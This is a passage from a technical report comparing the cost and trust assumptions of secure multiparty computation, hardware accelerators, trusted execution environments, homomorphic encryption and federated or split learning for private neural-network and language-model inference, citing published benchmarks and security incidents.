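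The team designed a small network with 800,000 parameters for this task. The part that processes the secret molecule is especially small and needs only 12,624 comparisons to compute ReLU and find maximum values. A prediction takes 37 rounds, and each server sends 0.5 MB.

Comparisons of this kind suit GPUs less well than matrix products do. Each comparison takes 63 steps, and every step needs the result of the previous one, so the GPU can save time only by working on many comparisons at once. In the team's first version, the GPU started several small programs for every step and kept writing intermediate results to its slow main memory. The final version runs all 63 steps in one program. For a batch of 256 molecules, this cut the computation time from 6.48 to 0.76 seconds, an 8.5-fold speedup. The total time per molecule fell only threefold, from 33.7 to 11.5 milliseconds.

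The servers spend the rest of the time waiting for rounds and sending data. Larger batches shorten the wait per molecule. With a delay of one millisecond per round, 37 rounds add 37 milliseconds for a single molecule, but 0.037 milliseconds per molecule in a batch of 1,000. Larger batches also keep more of the GPU busy, which reduces the computation time per molecule. But neither a larger batch nor a faster GPU reduces the data that the servers send for each molecule.

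The team measured this with two GPUs in one workstation, limiting the connection between them to one gigabit per second and adding a short delay:

| Molecules per batch | Computation (ms per molecule) | Communication (ms per molecule) | Total (ms per molecule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56.9 | 10.6 | 67.8 |
| 64 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 20.9 |
| 256 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| 1,024 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 9.5 |

With the largest batch, even an infinitely fast GPU would save less than a millisecond. The communication times may be up to twice what they would be on separate machines, because traffic in both directions shared the same gigabit of bandwidth. When the competition's organisers tested the system over a real network, with two workstations and newer H100 GPUs, it took 8.1 to 9.2 milliseconds per molecule in batches of 64.

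Changing the protocol made a bigger difference than the faster GPU program. When the servers compared numbers by adding their shares bit by bit, each had to send 13.2 MB per molecule, and a prediction took 219 milliseconds instead of 10. The speed also depends on the protein and the weights being public. If they were secret too, each server would send 41.5 MB, taking about two thirds of a second on the same connection.

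The competition timed only the online phase, not the dealer's preparation. The dealer needed 78 seconds to prepare the material for 512 molecules, or about 150 milliseconds each, 15 times as long as the prediction. Each server's keys take up more than 10 MB per molecule, so screening 100,000 molecules would use over a terabyte per server. This doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the servers have to load the keys in batches.

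### How far the bottleneck has moved

When the parties are in the same machine, computation can still take most of the online time, so a better GPU would help. It would help much less on the slower links. If FuseFSS's computation took no time, a BERT-Base query would go from 3.4 to 2.3 seconds on the faster of the two projected connections, and from 9.9 to 8.9 seconds on the slower one.

GPUs can also speed up part of the preprocessing. Ma and colleagues generated 13.7 GB of keys in about a second, which suggests the drug-target system's 78 seconds could be cut considerably. Delivering the keys is harder to speed up, and function secret sharing moves much of the online phase's traffic into this step.

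## What can chips built for encrypted computation add?

Special chips can make one part of a private computation hundreds of times faster, but the other parts then take up nearly all of the running time. A recent chip design for MPC generates oblivious transfers up to 237 times faster in simulation, yet whole neural networks run only about two to three times faster on a good network connection.

Most chips designed for encrypted computation haven't been built yet. Their designers estimate the speed by simulation, or test the circuits on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can be set up to behave like the planned one. Of the designs discussed here, only Intel's Heracles is a finished chip, and it is made for homomorphic encryption, not MPC.

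### Generating oblivious transfers

Two-party systems without a dealer, such as BumbleBee, use OT for comparisons, GELU and softmax. They need huge numbers of OTs, about 34 million for the first layer of the image network ResNet-18. In *Ironman*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025) timed several systems that combine HE and MPC. When these systems used graphics processors and efficient protocols for the matrix products, generating OTs took 51% to 69% of the running time.

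Making an OT from scratch requires slow public-key cryptography. The parties therefore make a small stock this way and stretch it into a much larger one. To get about 17 million OTs, they take two steps:

1. They grow 2,100 trees of random numbers. One party starts each tree with a secret seed and uses a cipher to turn it into two numbers, then four, and so on up to 8,192. The other party can reconstruct all of these except one, for which it gets an altered version. The first party doesn't know which one that is.
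2. The two parties' lists now differ in only one place per tree, which is too regular to be secure. Each party therefore combines every number with ten others, picked from scattered positions in a list of 480,000 that it already has.

Computation limits the first step because the cipher has to run millions of times. The second step is limited by memory, since it makes about 170 million 16-byte reads in an irregular order and does only one simple operation per read. The data don't fit in the processor's cache, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

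Ironman is a design for a small processor that addresses both problems. It replaces the usual cipher, AES, which produces one number per call, with ChaCha8, which produces four. Each point in the tree can then branch four ways, so producing four numbers takes one call instead of six. In simulation, this made the trees six times faster to grow without using more chip area.

For the second step, the designers put the processor on the memory module. It reads from several groups of memory chips at once, combines the numbers there and returns only the results. The positions to read are public and never change, so the parties can sort them once in advance so that reads from nearby positions happen together.

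### How much faster does the whole network run?

Ironman generated OTs 3.7 to 39 times faster than a 24-core processor with a 256 KB cache, and 5 to 237 times faster with a 1 MB cache. The results vary because larger batches of OTs make poorer use of the cache. If OTs take up a share p of the running time and become s times faster, the whole computation becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

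Lin and colleagues also ran the same OT protocol on a graphics processor, which was 5.9 times faster than the ordinary one. The formula gives these overall speedups:

| Share of time spent on OTs | OTs 5.9 times faster (GPU) | 39 times faster | 237 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 69% | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The difference between 39 and 237 hardly matters to the user. The parties could get much of the possible gain from a graphics processor they may already own.

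Lin and colleagues report an overall speedup of 2.1 to 3.4 times, although the lowest speedup in their detailed results for a 3-gigabit connection is 1.95. The top figure is higher than the formula allows, partly because the published table contains an error. BERT-Large went from 1,392.8 to 421.6 seconds, which is a speedup of 3.3 times, not 3.4.

That is still slightly more than 3.2. If OTs took 69% of the original time, everything else took about 432 seconds, but the new total is ten seconds less. The formula assumes everything else stays the same, but Ironman also lets the two parties swap the roles of sender and receiver during a matrix product. In separate tests, this halved the traffic of a matrix product and made it 1.4 times faster. A similar saving would easily account for the ten seconds. The 69% is also a rounded maximum over several networks, and the share for BERT-Large could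 be a little higher.

On a slower connection (400 megabits per second with a 20-millisecond delay), the networks ran only 1.3 to 1.8 times faster. BERT-Base still took 437 seconds. Ironman saved 338 seconds on the fast connection but only 230 on the slow one, perhaps because the ordinary processor could generate some of the OTs while it waited for messages.

All of these figures come from simulation. The processor would take up 1.5 to 3 square millimetres, compared with about 100 for a typical memory chip. But someone would have to manufacture it, because existing memory modules with built-in processors are too slow or lack the right circuits. The processor also wouldn't help systems like CrypTen that get their random material from a dealer.

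### Replacing the dealer with two chips

Systems based on function secret sharing are instead limited by the supply of single-use keys. These keys also come from trees of random numbers, and each level of a tree needs a correction that depends on both keys' secret seeds. A dealer knows all the seeds, so it can calculate the corrections easily. Without a dealer, the two parties have to calculate them under MPC, one level at a time. By the formula for a recent protocol, making the key for comparing a 32-bit number takes 16 × 32 + 7 = 519 rounds, though the parties can make many keys in the same rounds.

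Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KORD*, propose giving each party a special chip. When the parties install the chips, the two chips check each other's identity and agree on a common secret. They then make each key as follows:

1. Each party gives its own chip its share of the mask and of the function's output value.
2. The chips encrypt these shares, and the parties exchange the encrypted messages. For a 32-bit number, each message is eight bytes long. This is the only round.
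3. Each chip decrypts both messages and adds up the shares, so it now knows the complete function. It calculates the seeds for both keys from the common secret.
4. Each chip builds the key, gives its own party only that party's half, and erases the rest.

Processing one key at a time keeps the encryption circuits busy only 8% of the time, because each level of the tree can't be computed until the previous one is finished. The chip therefore processes 16 keys at once, which keeps the circuits busy more than 99% of the time.

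Peng and colleagues compared three ways of getting the keys for one ResNet-18 query, which uses 6.7 million trees. The connection ran at one gigabit per second:

| Source of the keys | Making and delivering keys (seconds) | Online phase (seconds) | Share of time spent on keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive protocol, no dealer | at least 363.6 | 11.4 | at least 96.9% |
| Dealer | 54.3 | 11.4 | 82.6% |
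| KORD | 1.5 | 11.4 | 11.9% |

The whole query would take about 13 seconds with KORD, compared with 66 seconds with a dealer and more than six minutes with the interactive protocol. Only the dealer's time and the online phase were measured. The interactive protocol's time is a lower bound calculated from its formula, and KORD's is an estimate based on the circuit design.

The team tested the circuits on an FPGA board. In the test, 60 keys matched the reference software's output exactly, and the board reached the predicted rate of 4.8 million keys per second. They used only one board, though, rather than two at separate sites, and they haven't manufactured a chip. The estimate also leaves out the time to move keys from the chip to the party's computer. A faster version of the circuit would produce 6.9 GB of keys per second, and the team hasn't built a connection that could carry that much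 data.

### The price of trusting the chips

Each chip holds the complete mask, so anyone who physically breaks into either chip and reads its secrets gets both parties' keys and masks. An attacker who also sees the opened values can then work out the private inputs, as a dishonest dealer could.

The chip that could expose A's data is in B's building, where B has plenty of time and privacy to attack it, and A may never find out. The identity check at installation doesn't protect against such an attack. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that KORD moves the trust elsewhere rather than removing it. They also haven't tested whether the chip leaks secrets through its power use or timing.

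Attackers could break into a dealer remotely, because it runs ordinary software on a networked machine. The chips are harder to attack this way because they load no software and accept only messages in a fixed format. They may therefore suit two companies that mainly fear hackers, but not companies that worry their partner might take a chip apart.

Researchers added a little trusted hardware to MPC before KORD. In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues gave trusted hardware a limited role in a protocol between two cloud providers. PPMLAC, a chipset from 2022, also relies on trusted chips for machine learning on secret shares. KORD uses PPMLAC's procedure for pairing the chips.

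DFA puts a trusted module next to the cache of each party's graphics processor. The module makes each part of a key when it is needed and uses it immediately, so the parties never send or store keys. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* reports that DFA cut a BERT-Base query from 18.8 to 1.42 seconds and the offline traffic from 17.1 to 0.1 GB. The paper's own design, VIGOR-DFA, adds protection against a malicious host or graphics processor and takes 3.83 seconds. These times come from performance models, not finished chips.

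The paper also raises a more basic objection to designs like its own. A module that generates the mask r and sees the opened value x + r can subtract r to get x. Once the parties trust the module, splitting the function into keys adds no formal secrecy, and the module might as well compute the function directly. In the model, doing so took 3.82 seconds instead of 3.83. The designers kept function secret sharing partly because it works with existing software. Secret sharing still protects the data from everything outside the module, including the operating system and the graphics processor.

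### Garbled circuits

Garbled circuits have a much larger computational overhead. *HAAC* (Mo, Gopinath and Reagen, 2022) found them on average 198,000 times slower than ordinary computing across eight small benchmarks. A single AND gate can take four AES encryptions, and every bit becomes a 128-bit number.

HAAC combines a chip design with a compiler. A garbled circuit always runs the same gates in the same order, so the compiler can plan every movement of data in advance, and the chip doesn't need the circuits that ordinary processors use to predict what comes next. The chip keeps recent results in a small memory because later gates tend to use them soon. On average, only 16% of results have to go to main memory.

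In simulation, HAAC ran the benchmarks 589 times faster than a desktop processor when HAAC used ordinary memory, and 2,627 times faster when it used high-bandwidth memory. Dividing the original 198,000-fold slowdown by these figures suggests that garbled circuits would still be roughly 340 and 75 times slower than ordinary computing, respectively.

The chip also doesn't shrink the encrypted tables that one party must send to the other. Each AND gate needs its own 32-byte table. One benchmark, which sorts a list, has 12.5 million gates, a third of them AND gates, so its tables total about 134 MB. The simulation's ordinary memory could supply them in four milliseconds, but a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take over 100 milliseconds. The sender can transmit the tables before the inputs are known, but each table can be used only once.

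The ReLU benchmark uses about 32 AND gates per number, which require roughly 1 KB of tables. CrypTen sends less than half as much data for a ReLU but needs eight rounds of communication. If the connection between the parties is slow, the evaluating party would spend most of its time with HAAC waiting for tables.

### Heracles and homomorphic encryption

Intel showed its Heracles chip at a chip design conference in February 2026, having developed it over five years under a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Privacy Guides' *Intel's Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026), citing an article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that Heracles was 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a conventional processor across seven key operations of homomorphic encryption. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* identifies that processor as a 24-core Intel Xeon.

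In a live demonstration, Intel's Heracles chip checked an encrypted ballot in 14 microseconds, while a Xeon processor took 15 milliseconds. Checking 100 million ballots would take 23 minutes on Heracles and 17 days on the Xeon, according to daily.dev's *Intel's Heracles chip speeds up FHE computing*.

Heracles suits HE because HE's encrypted numbers are very large and the server must apply the same operations to many values at once. The chip has many parallel computing units and fast memory to keep them supplied. A chip like this would do little for a system such as CrypTen, which works on 64-bit shares and spends much of its time on communication. It could speed up the encrypted matrix products in hybrids like BumbleBee, but matrix products were no longer the main bottleneck in the systems that Lin and colleagues timed.

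Heracles is thousands of times faster than a Xeon when both work on encrypted data, but how much slower it remains than ordinary computing depends on how slow HE was to begin with. IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, puts HE's slowdown at thousands to tens of thousands of times. In 2022, Mo and colleagues put it higher, at 100,000 to a million times, for the kinds of HE that work on integers. ITdaily's claim that the chip can process encrypted data "without a significant performance dip" goes further than these figures support.

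**The remaining gaps below are calculated from these figures, not measured:**

| Slowdown of HE on ordinary hardware | Remaining slowdown if the chip is 5,547 times faster | Remaining slowdown if the chip is 1,074 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| 100,000 | 18 | 93 |
| 1,000,000 | 180 | 930 |

The lowest figures are too hopeful for neural networks. They hold only if a whole program speeds up as much as its basic operations, and Ironman's results give good reason to doubt that. They also use a Xeon as the baseline, but a company that doesn't need encryption would run its network on a graphics processor.

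Language models are a better starting point. On one H100, TurboFHE took at least 250 times as long as ordinary software took to run a slightly smaller model on an older graphics processor. To close this gap, Heracles would have to be at least 250 times faster at HE than an H100. The published comparison with a Xeon can't show whether it is, because graphics processors are also much faster than a Xeon at this work.

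Intel has announced no plans to sell Heracles. According to daily.dev, several smaller companies are trying to bring HE chips to market, including Fabric Cryptography, Cornami and Optalysys. Another, Niobium Microsystems, has announced a $6.9 million deal to have its chip made with Samsung's 8-nanometre process.

The software is also at an early stage. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes a Google compiler that turns an already trained model into a program that runs on encrypted data. Its four published examples are "small, but nontrivial models". For large language models, Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi consider existing homomorphic encryption systems "far from practical deployment" (*Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, 2026).

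### Can a chip reduce messages without adding trust?

For parties on different continents, a chip would help most if it reduced the traffic and the number of rounds. The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Stage of development | Traffic before the query | Traffic and rounds during the query | Hardware that both parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironman | Simulated | About the same | Less traffic for some matrix products, same rounds | None |
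| KORD | Tested on an FPGA, network times estimated | Far less | Unchanged | Both chips |
| DFA | Modelled | Far less | Unchanged | Both modules |
| HAAC | Simulated | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |
| Heracles | Working chip | None between servers | One query and one answer | None |

The two designs that save the most traffic for MPC also require additional trust, and they reduce only the traffic sent before the query. With KORD, a ResNet-18 query still takes 66 rounds and 60.6 MB online. On a 40-megabit-per-second connection with a 100-millisecond delay, a dealer would need about 15 minutes to deliver the keys before the query, while KORD's messages would take ten seconds. The online phase would then need up to 19 more seconds for waiting and sending data, however fast the chips were.

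Trusted chips could also shorten the online phase if they computed the nonlinear functions themselves. Two chips with access to the secret could replace the seven rounds of a CrypTen comparison with a single exchange of encrypted shares. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration* mentions this approach in connection with PPMLAC and STAMP, another system with small trusted modules. The parties would have to trust the chips with the data as well as the masks.

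Ironman's reduction in traffic requires no additional trust, because each party uses the processor only for work it would otherwise do on its own machine. But the reduction comes from swapping roles, which an ordinary processor can also do, though more slowly.

Faster chips can also help less directly, by making it worthwhile to compute more in order to send less. The protocol that Ironman speeds up, for example, sends far less data than older ways of generating OTs but takes more than four times as much computation. HE makes the same trade on a much larger scale. A hybrid like BumbleBee could use one chip for its encrypted matrix products and another for its OTs, but the parties would still need every round of communication that the nonlinear functions require.

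## What do people use instead, and would cheaper MPC replace it?

The main alternative to MPC for private language models is trusted hardware, which typically slows a model by less than a factor of three. Sigma, one of the fastest MPC systems, was 73 times slower than ordinary software, not counting the time spent on its keys. Engineers use federated learning to train on data from many people, and it needs MPC only to add up numbers.

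Many companies use neither. De Poorter (2026) writes in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that most companies keep AI away from their most sensitive data or run smaller models on their own hardware. De Poorter has a commercial interest as the head of Belfort, which sells encrypted computing, but the description is plausible. A company that runs a model itself doesn't have to trust a provider, but the best open models need expensive machines. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $550,000 to $1 million for a cluster that can run Kimi K3, a leading open model.

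### Federated learning and secure aggregation

In federated learning, clients such as phones send a server only their changes to the weights, but those changes can still reveal the clients' data. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han rebuilt training images almost pixel for pixel from the gradients alone.

The server doesn't need the individual changes, only their sum. In 2017, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google published a protocol called secure aggregation that reveals the sum and nothing else. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Here are three clients with a change to one weight, modulo 100:

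| Client | Change | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +62 (with B), +45 (with C) | 14 |
| B | 5 | −62 (with A), +91 (with C) | 34 |
| C | 11 | −45 (with A), −91 (with B) | 75 |

The server adds 14, 34 and 75 and gets 123, which is 23 modulo 100. This equals 7 + 5 + 11 because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

A real network needs a mask for every weight. To avoid sending all these masks to one another, each pair of clients agrees on one short secret, which both expand into the same long list of random-looking numbers to use as masks.

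Phones often lose their connection. If C disappears after agreeing on its masks, the server gets 14 + 34 = 48 instead of 12, because nothing cancels the 45 and the 91. The clients therefore secret-share their short secrets with one another beforehand, so that a large enough group can help the server remove a missing client's masks. But if C's message is only late, the server could unmask it when it arrives. To prevent this, each client also adds a mask of its own and secret-shares that too. For any one client, the others help the server reconstruct either the pairwise masks or the client's own mask, but never both.

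The protocol takes four rounds if everyone follows it. For 1,024 clients that each send about a million 16-bit numbers, Bonawitz and colleagues report 1.73 times the traffic of sending the numbers unprotected, or about 3.6 MB per client. VeilTune, which trains entirely under MPC, uses 25.9 GB of traffic per step to train an eighth as many numbers. Secure aggregation uses much less because each client computes its matrix products and nonlinear functions on its own unprotected data. The only joint operation is addition, which needs no triples.

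Secure aggregation is the form of MPC that has been used in practice for deep learning. Google developed it for models such as the one that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. Every client receives the model, so the developer can't keep the weights secret from them. Each client must also be able to train the model, which rules out large language models on phones. And if the server controls all clients but one, it can subtract their model changes from the total to recover the remaining client's changes.

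### Split learning

In split learning, which Vepakomma and colleagues preferred, the client runs the first layers of the network and sends their activations to the server. The client does much less work than in federated learning and never receives the rest of the network. But unlike the shares in MPC, the activations aren't random, because the later layers need the information in them.

An attacker can use that information to recover the input. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked a language model divided between a protected machine and an ordinary server, and recovered more than 97.5% of the tokens from unmasked activations. They tested inference rather than training, and the model was divided differently than in split learning, but the problem is the same. Split learning keeps the raw data on the client's machine, but it doesn't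 keep them secret from a server that tries to reconstruct them.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and can prove which code is running. A private query to a language model usually works like this:

1. The customer's software asks the TEE for a certificate, called an attestation. The chip signs a fingerprint of the code it has loaded, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
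2. The software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of code the customer trusts.
3. It encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it.
4. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

Inside the TEE, the model runs on ordinary numbers, so it doesn't need secret shares, rounds of communication or an approximation of GELU. The weights can also stay secret from the customer.

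Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, measured the overhead for Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 graphics processor:

| Measurement | What the team varied | Overhead of the protected mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | Batches of 1 to 64 queries | 35–63% |
| Time between tokens | Batches of 1 to 64 queries | 35–74% |
| Time to the first token | Prompts of 32 to 1,024 tokens | 11–38% |

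The overhead was lowest for large batches and long prompts. Most of it arises because the main processor and the graphics processor have to encrypt everything they exchange and copy it through an extra buffer. With more text to process, the graphics processor spends more time computing for each byte it exchanges. This also explains why Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports a much lower figure, less than 1% added delay, for a model with 32 billion parameters and prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

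Several companies now offer TEEs for language models. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added them to its Model Vault service in September 2026 at no extra charge (Kerner, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, 2026). Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report. On November 25, OpenAI began testing a similar service, Private Inference, with a few business customers (Faisal, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes it as an alpha version with no published price (*OpenAI测试私密推理功能*, 2026).

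Some consumer products also use TEEs. The Brave browser uses them for one of the models in its assistant, as K (2026) reports in *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats*. Semafor's *startups bet on encrypted ai to win over privacy wary users* describes a service from NEAR that decrypts prompts only inside protected Intel or Nvidia hardware. However, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that TEEs don't reconcile AI features with encrypted messaging.

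### How TEEs fail

The customer has to trust the chip maker, the code inside the TEE and, to some extent, whoever has the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server. They placed a device that cost less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processor encrypts the same data at the same address identically every time, and these repetitions let the researchers recover keys that Intel chips use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass for a TEE.

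Intel and AMD do not promise protection against attacks of this kind. Schambach and colleagues list memory probing among the attacks that EnclaveX should withstand, but exclude side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing. EnclaveX relies on Intel's TEE, so TEE.fail gives reason to doubt that it withstands memory probing.

The failures so far in commercial services had simpler causes. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes three from the autumn of 2026:

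- Phala, which runs models only in TEEs, had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. A security researcher had planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers, and someone tried to use them. Phala was apparently one of three providers that the reseller OpenRouter then disconnected.
- At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code inside the TEE in early November. The model-serving software had an administrator function without a password, and a second flaw let outside requests reach it.
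- Venice, which resells access to such models, sent the key for encrypting the answer outside the encrypted part of the message. Anyone who controlled Venice's server could replace it with their own key and read the answers.

Volunteers had inspected some of this software. One group noticed NEAR AI's missing password in August but did not find the two flaws that made it dangerous. Four reviews of Venice, including Miller's own, overlooked the problem with the key. Miller knows of only one professional audit, which covered a component that all three services use.

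Attestation proves which code is running but doesn't prove that the code is safe. MPC software also has bugs, but an attacker who breaks into one party gets only shares of the data. To read the data itself, the attacker must usually break into a second party or exploit a flaw in the protocol.

### Homomorphic encryption and Bel-0

Belfort released Bel-0 on November 30, 2026. It uses homomorphic encryption (HE) to run Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted prompts, and De Poorter describes it as the first large language model that runs entirely on encrypted data. It needs eight B200 graphics processors and starts to answer within five seconds. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives its speed after that as 1.7 tokens per second, or about 590 milliseconds per token. Software that runs without encryption takes tens of milliseconds per token, even for a model nine times larger.

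A request with a 100-token answer takes about 1.4 MB of traffic. BumbleBee, the MPC system that needs no dealer, sends 5.6 GB for a single token. But the customer has to upload 45 GB of evaluation keys, which let the server compute on the encrypted data but not decrypt it. The upload takes about an hour at 100 megabits per second and happens only once, whereas Sigma needs hundreds of gigabytes of new keys for every query.

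The public version of Bel-0 doesn't yet provide the privacy expected of HE. According to Belfort's own list of limitations, all users of the preview share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. Belfort can therefore decrypt users' prompts, and so can anyone who intercepts them. This contradicts De Poorter's statement that only the user holds the key to the answer. Belfort tells people to use only test data. It chose a shared key to avoid storing 45 GB for every user, and says that testers have already run the system with their own keys.

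Other limits are harder to remove. Prompts can have at most 128 tokens, and a prompt and its answer can total at most 513. The eight processors serve one user at a time. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $360 per million tokens. Providers usually charge less than $1 per million for ordinary models of this size.

The server could also run a different model from the one it advertises, because Bel-0 doesn't prove that the server computed the answer correctly. The server also sees when a request arrives, which address it came from and how large it is. Belfort plans models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, and chips that it expects to make encrypted AI cheaper than in-house models by 2029. These are a company's forecasts for its own product, but it has made real progress. Earlier in 2026, Lim and colleagues still saw room for "significant"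 further research before such systems became practical.

### Maverick: sending out only the matrix products

If the weights are public, a client can have a server compute the matrix products and do everything else itself. To get Mx, where M is a weight matrix and x is a secret list of activations, the client sends x + r, where r is a random mask, and the server returns M(x + r) = Mx + Mr. This resembles the first step in Beaver's method. The client must then subtract Mr, but computing Mr from scratch is as much work as computing Mx.

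Merbaum and colleagues avoid this by building the mask as r = Ge, where G is a public matrix and e is a secret list of almost all zeros. For a layer 16,384 numbers wide, e has 131,072 entries, only 154 of them nonzero. Someone computes P = MG once, in advance, for all clients. Each client can then find Mr by combining only 154 columns of P. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the mask looks random to anyone who doesn't know e.

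The client also checks the server's work. It first applies an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over about half of the entries in a longer list, because checking a few of the original entries at random would usually miss a single changed number. It then combines 31 random entries from the longer list and compares the result with the correct value, which it can calculate quickly from a precomputed table. Each test misses an error about once in a billion times, and the client runs two. For the layer above, masking and checking took the client 7 milliseconds on one processor thread, whereas computing the product itself would have taken 135 milliseconds.

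The client computes softmax, GELU and similar functions in ordinary floating point, since it is allowed to see its own data. This removes the slowest part of MPC but still requires one round of communication for every matrix product. Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, needs 257 rounds per token. With a 10-millisecond delay per round, the client would wait 2.6 seconds for each token. Between Stockholm and Seoul, it would wait more than a minute.

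Merbaum and colleagues therefore recommend the private mode for a single data centre, where a graphics processor in a TEE passes work to unprotected ones. With one protected and one unprotected processor, Maverick generated 18 to 22 tokens per second on a model with 72 billion parameters, not counting the time to prepare the masks. This is fast enough for a chatbot, but the user has to trust the TEE again, and the precomputed tables take a lot of storage.

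Huang and colleagues' system, Talaria, uses a similar division but keeps the weights secret from the client. A TEE masks the activations, and the provider's ordinary GPUs multiply the masked activations by the weights. With the masks, the attacks recovered only 1.34% of the tokens.

However, the published formula for the masks seems to leak some information about the activations. Each mask is a secret combination of a limited number of rows, and the cloud knows those rows. For example, if the only row is (1, 2), every mask has the form (r, 2r). If the activations are (3, 4) and r is 10, the cloud receives (13, 24). It can double the first number and subtract the second to get 2, which is also what the unmasked activations give. Huang and colleagues write that their masks cover the whole space, which is hard to reconcile with this formula. Merbaum and colleagues found a similar leak in an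 earlier system. The 1.34% shows that existing attacks fail, but an attack designed for these masks might still succeed.

### How the alternatives compare

| Method | Whom the data owner must trust | What others can learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Enough other clients | The sum of the changes; clients also get the model | Every client must train the model |
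| Split learning | The server | Much of the input | Little extra computation |
| TEE | The chip maker, the code and whoever has the machine | Nothing, unless one of these fails | Usually less than a threefold slowdown |
| HE | Their own software, and the server to compute correctly | Time, address and size of a request | About two tokens per second on eight processors |
| Maverick, private mode | Their own machine, or a nearby TEE | Time and size of a request | One round per matrix product, public weights |
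| MPC | The other parties not to collude and, in most systems, to follow the protocol | The agreed output | Slowdowns of about 73 to 100,000 times |

Making MPC ten times faster would not make it competitive with TEEs on speed. Sigma would still be seven times slower than ordinary software, or about 70 times slower with its keys included. People would have to choose MPC over TEEs because they trust it more, and it would still face several objections unrelated to speed.

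### What would remain if MPC cost nothing?

**Finding parties that won't collude.** PUMA needs three servers and Sigma needs a dealer, and a customer may not know any independent organisations that would take these roles. Even independent operators may be subject to the same court order. But designers add servers and dealers mainly to save time. If MPC added no overhead, a customer and a provider could run a two-party protocol without helpers, and the customer would only need to trust its own machine. People who can't take part in the protocol themselves would still need outside parties. Millions of phone users, for example, would have to stay online for the whole computation or hand their shares to servers they trust not to collude.

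**Malicious parties.** Only four of the 62 systems in Das and colleagues' study clearly withstand parties that break the rules. Huang and colleagues defend assuming that parties follow the rules, arguing that a cloud provider stays honest because customers would leave if they caught it cheating. This argument works only if customers can detect the cheating, and in the multiplication example at the start, B had no way to notice that A had announced a false number.

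This obstacle is also largely due to overhead, because cryptographers already know how to detect such cheating. If MPC added no overhead, it could include the checks. They would confirm that the parties had followed the protocol, but not that the provider had put in the right model. To check the model too, the protocol could compare the weights with a cryptographic fingerprint published by the provider. Without such a protocol, proofs for secret weights are slow. Merbaum and colleagues cite a system that takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single token of Llama 4. Even with these checks, a malicious party could quit before the others got their result.

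Engineers can't look at secret data to find wrong labels, duplicates or examples planted to manipulate the model. Federated learning has the same problem, since secure aggregation hides each participant's update, including harmful ones. If MPC added no overhead, the parties could run far more automatic checks, such as testing whether values are in a sensible range, removing duplicates across data sets, or measuring whether each owner's data improve the model on a trusted test set. They could also agree to reveal a small random sample of the data.

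These checks find only the problems that someone anticipated. An engineer who reads through the data may notice something no one was looking for, and MPC can't replace that. Each owner can still inspect its own data, but this doesn't help if that owner is the attacker. For training, the loss of manual inspection seems to be the hardest obstacle to overcome.

MPC hides the inputs and intermediate steps of training, but not what the trained model reveals. A model can memorise some of its training examples, and anyone who receives it can try to extract them. The usual remedy is differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one example and adds random noise, so that the model would be nearly the same without that example. The parties could generate the noise under MPC so that none of them could subtract it. The noise generally makes the model less accurate, especially with little data,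 and faster MPC wouldn't change that.

For ordinary queries, this matters less to the customer, because only the customer sees the answer. The provider takes a risk, because customers can use many answers to train a copy of its model, but they can already do that without MPC.

**Providers have little reason to offer MPC.** A provider that can't read prompts can't use them to improve its models, find faults or spot customers planning a crime. It would also have to change its whole system to give customers something most of them don't ask for.

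MPC with no overhead would solve part of this problem, because a provider could run a misuse detector inside the protocol and learn only whether it raised an alarm. OpenAI is already trying something comparable without MPC. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), an option related to Private Inference lets automated systems check for misuse without showing the content to staff.

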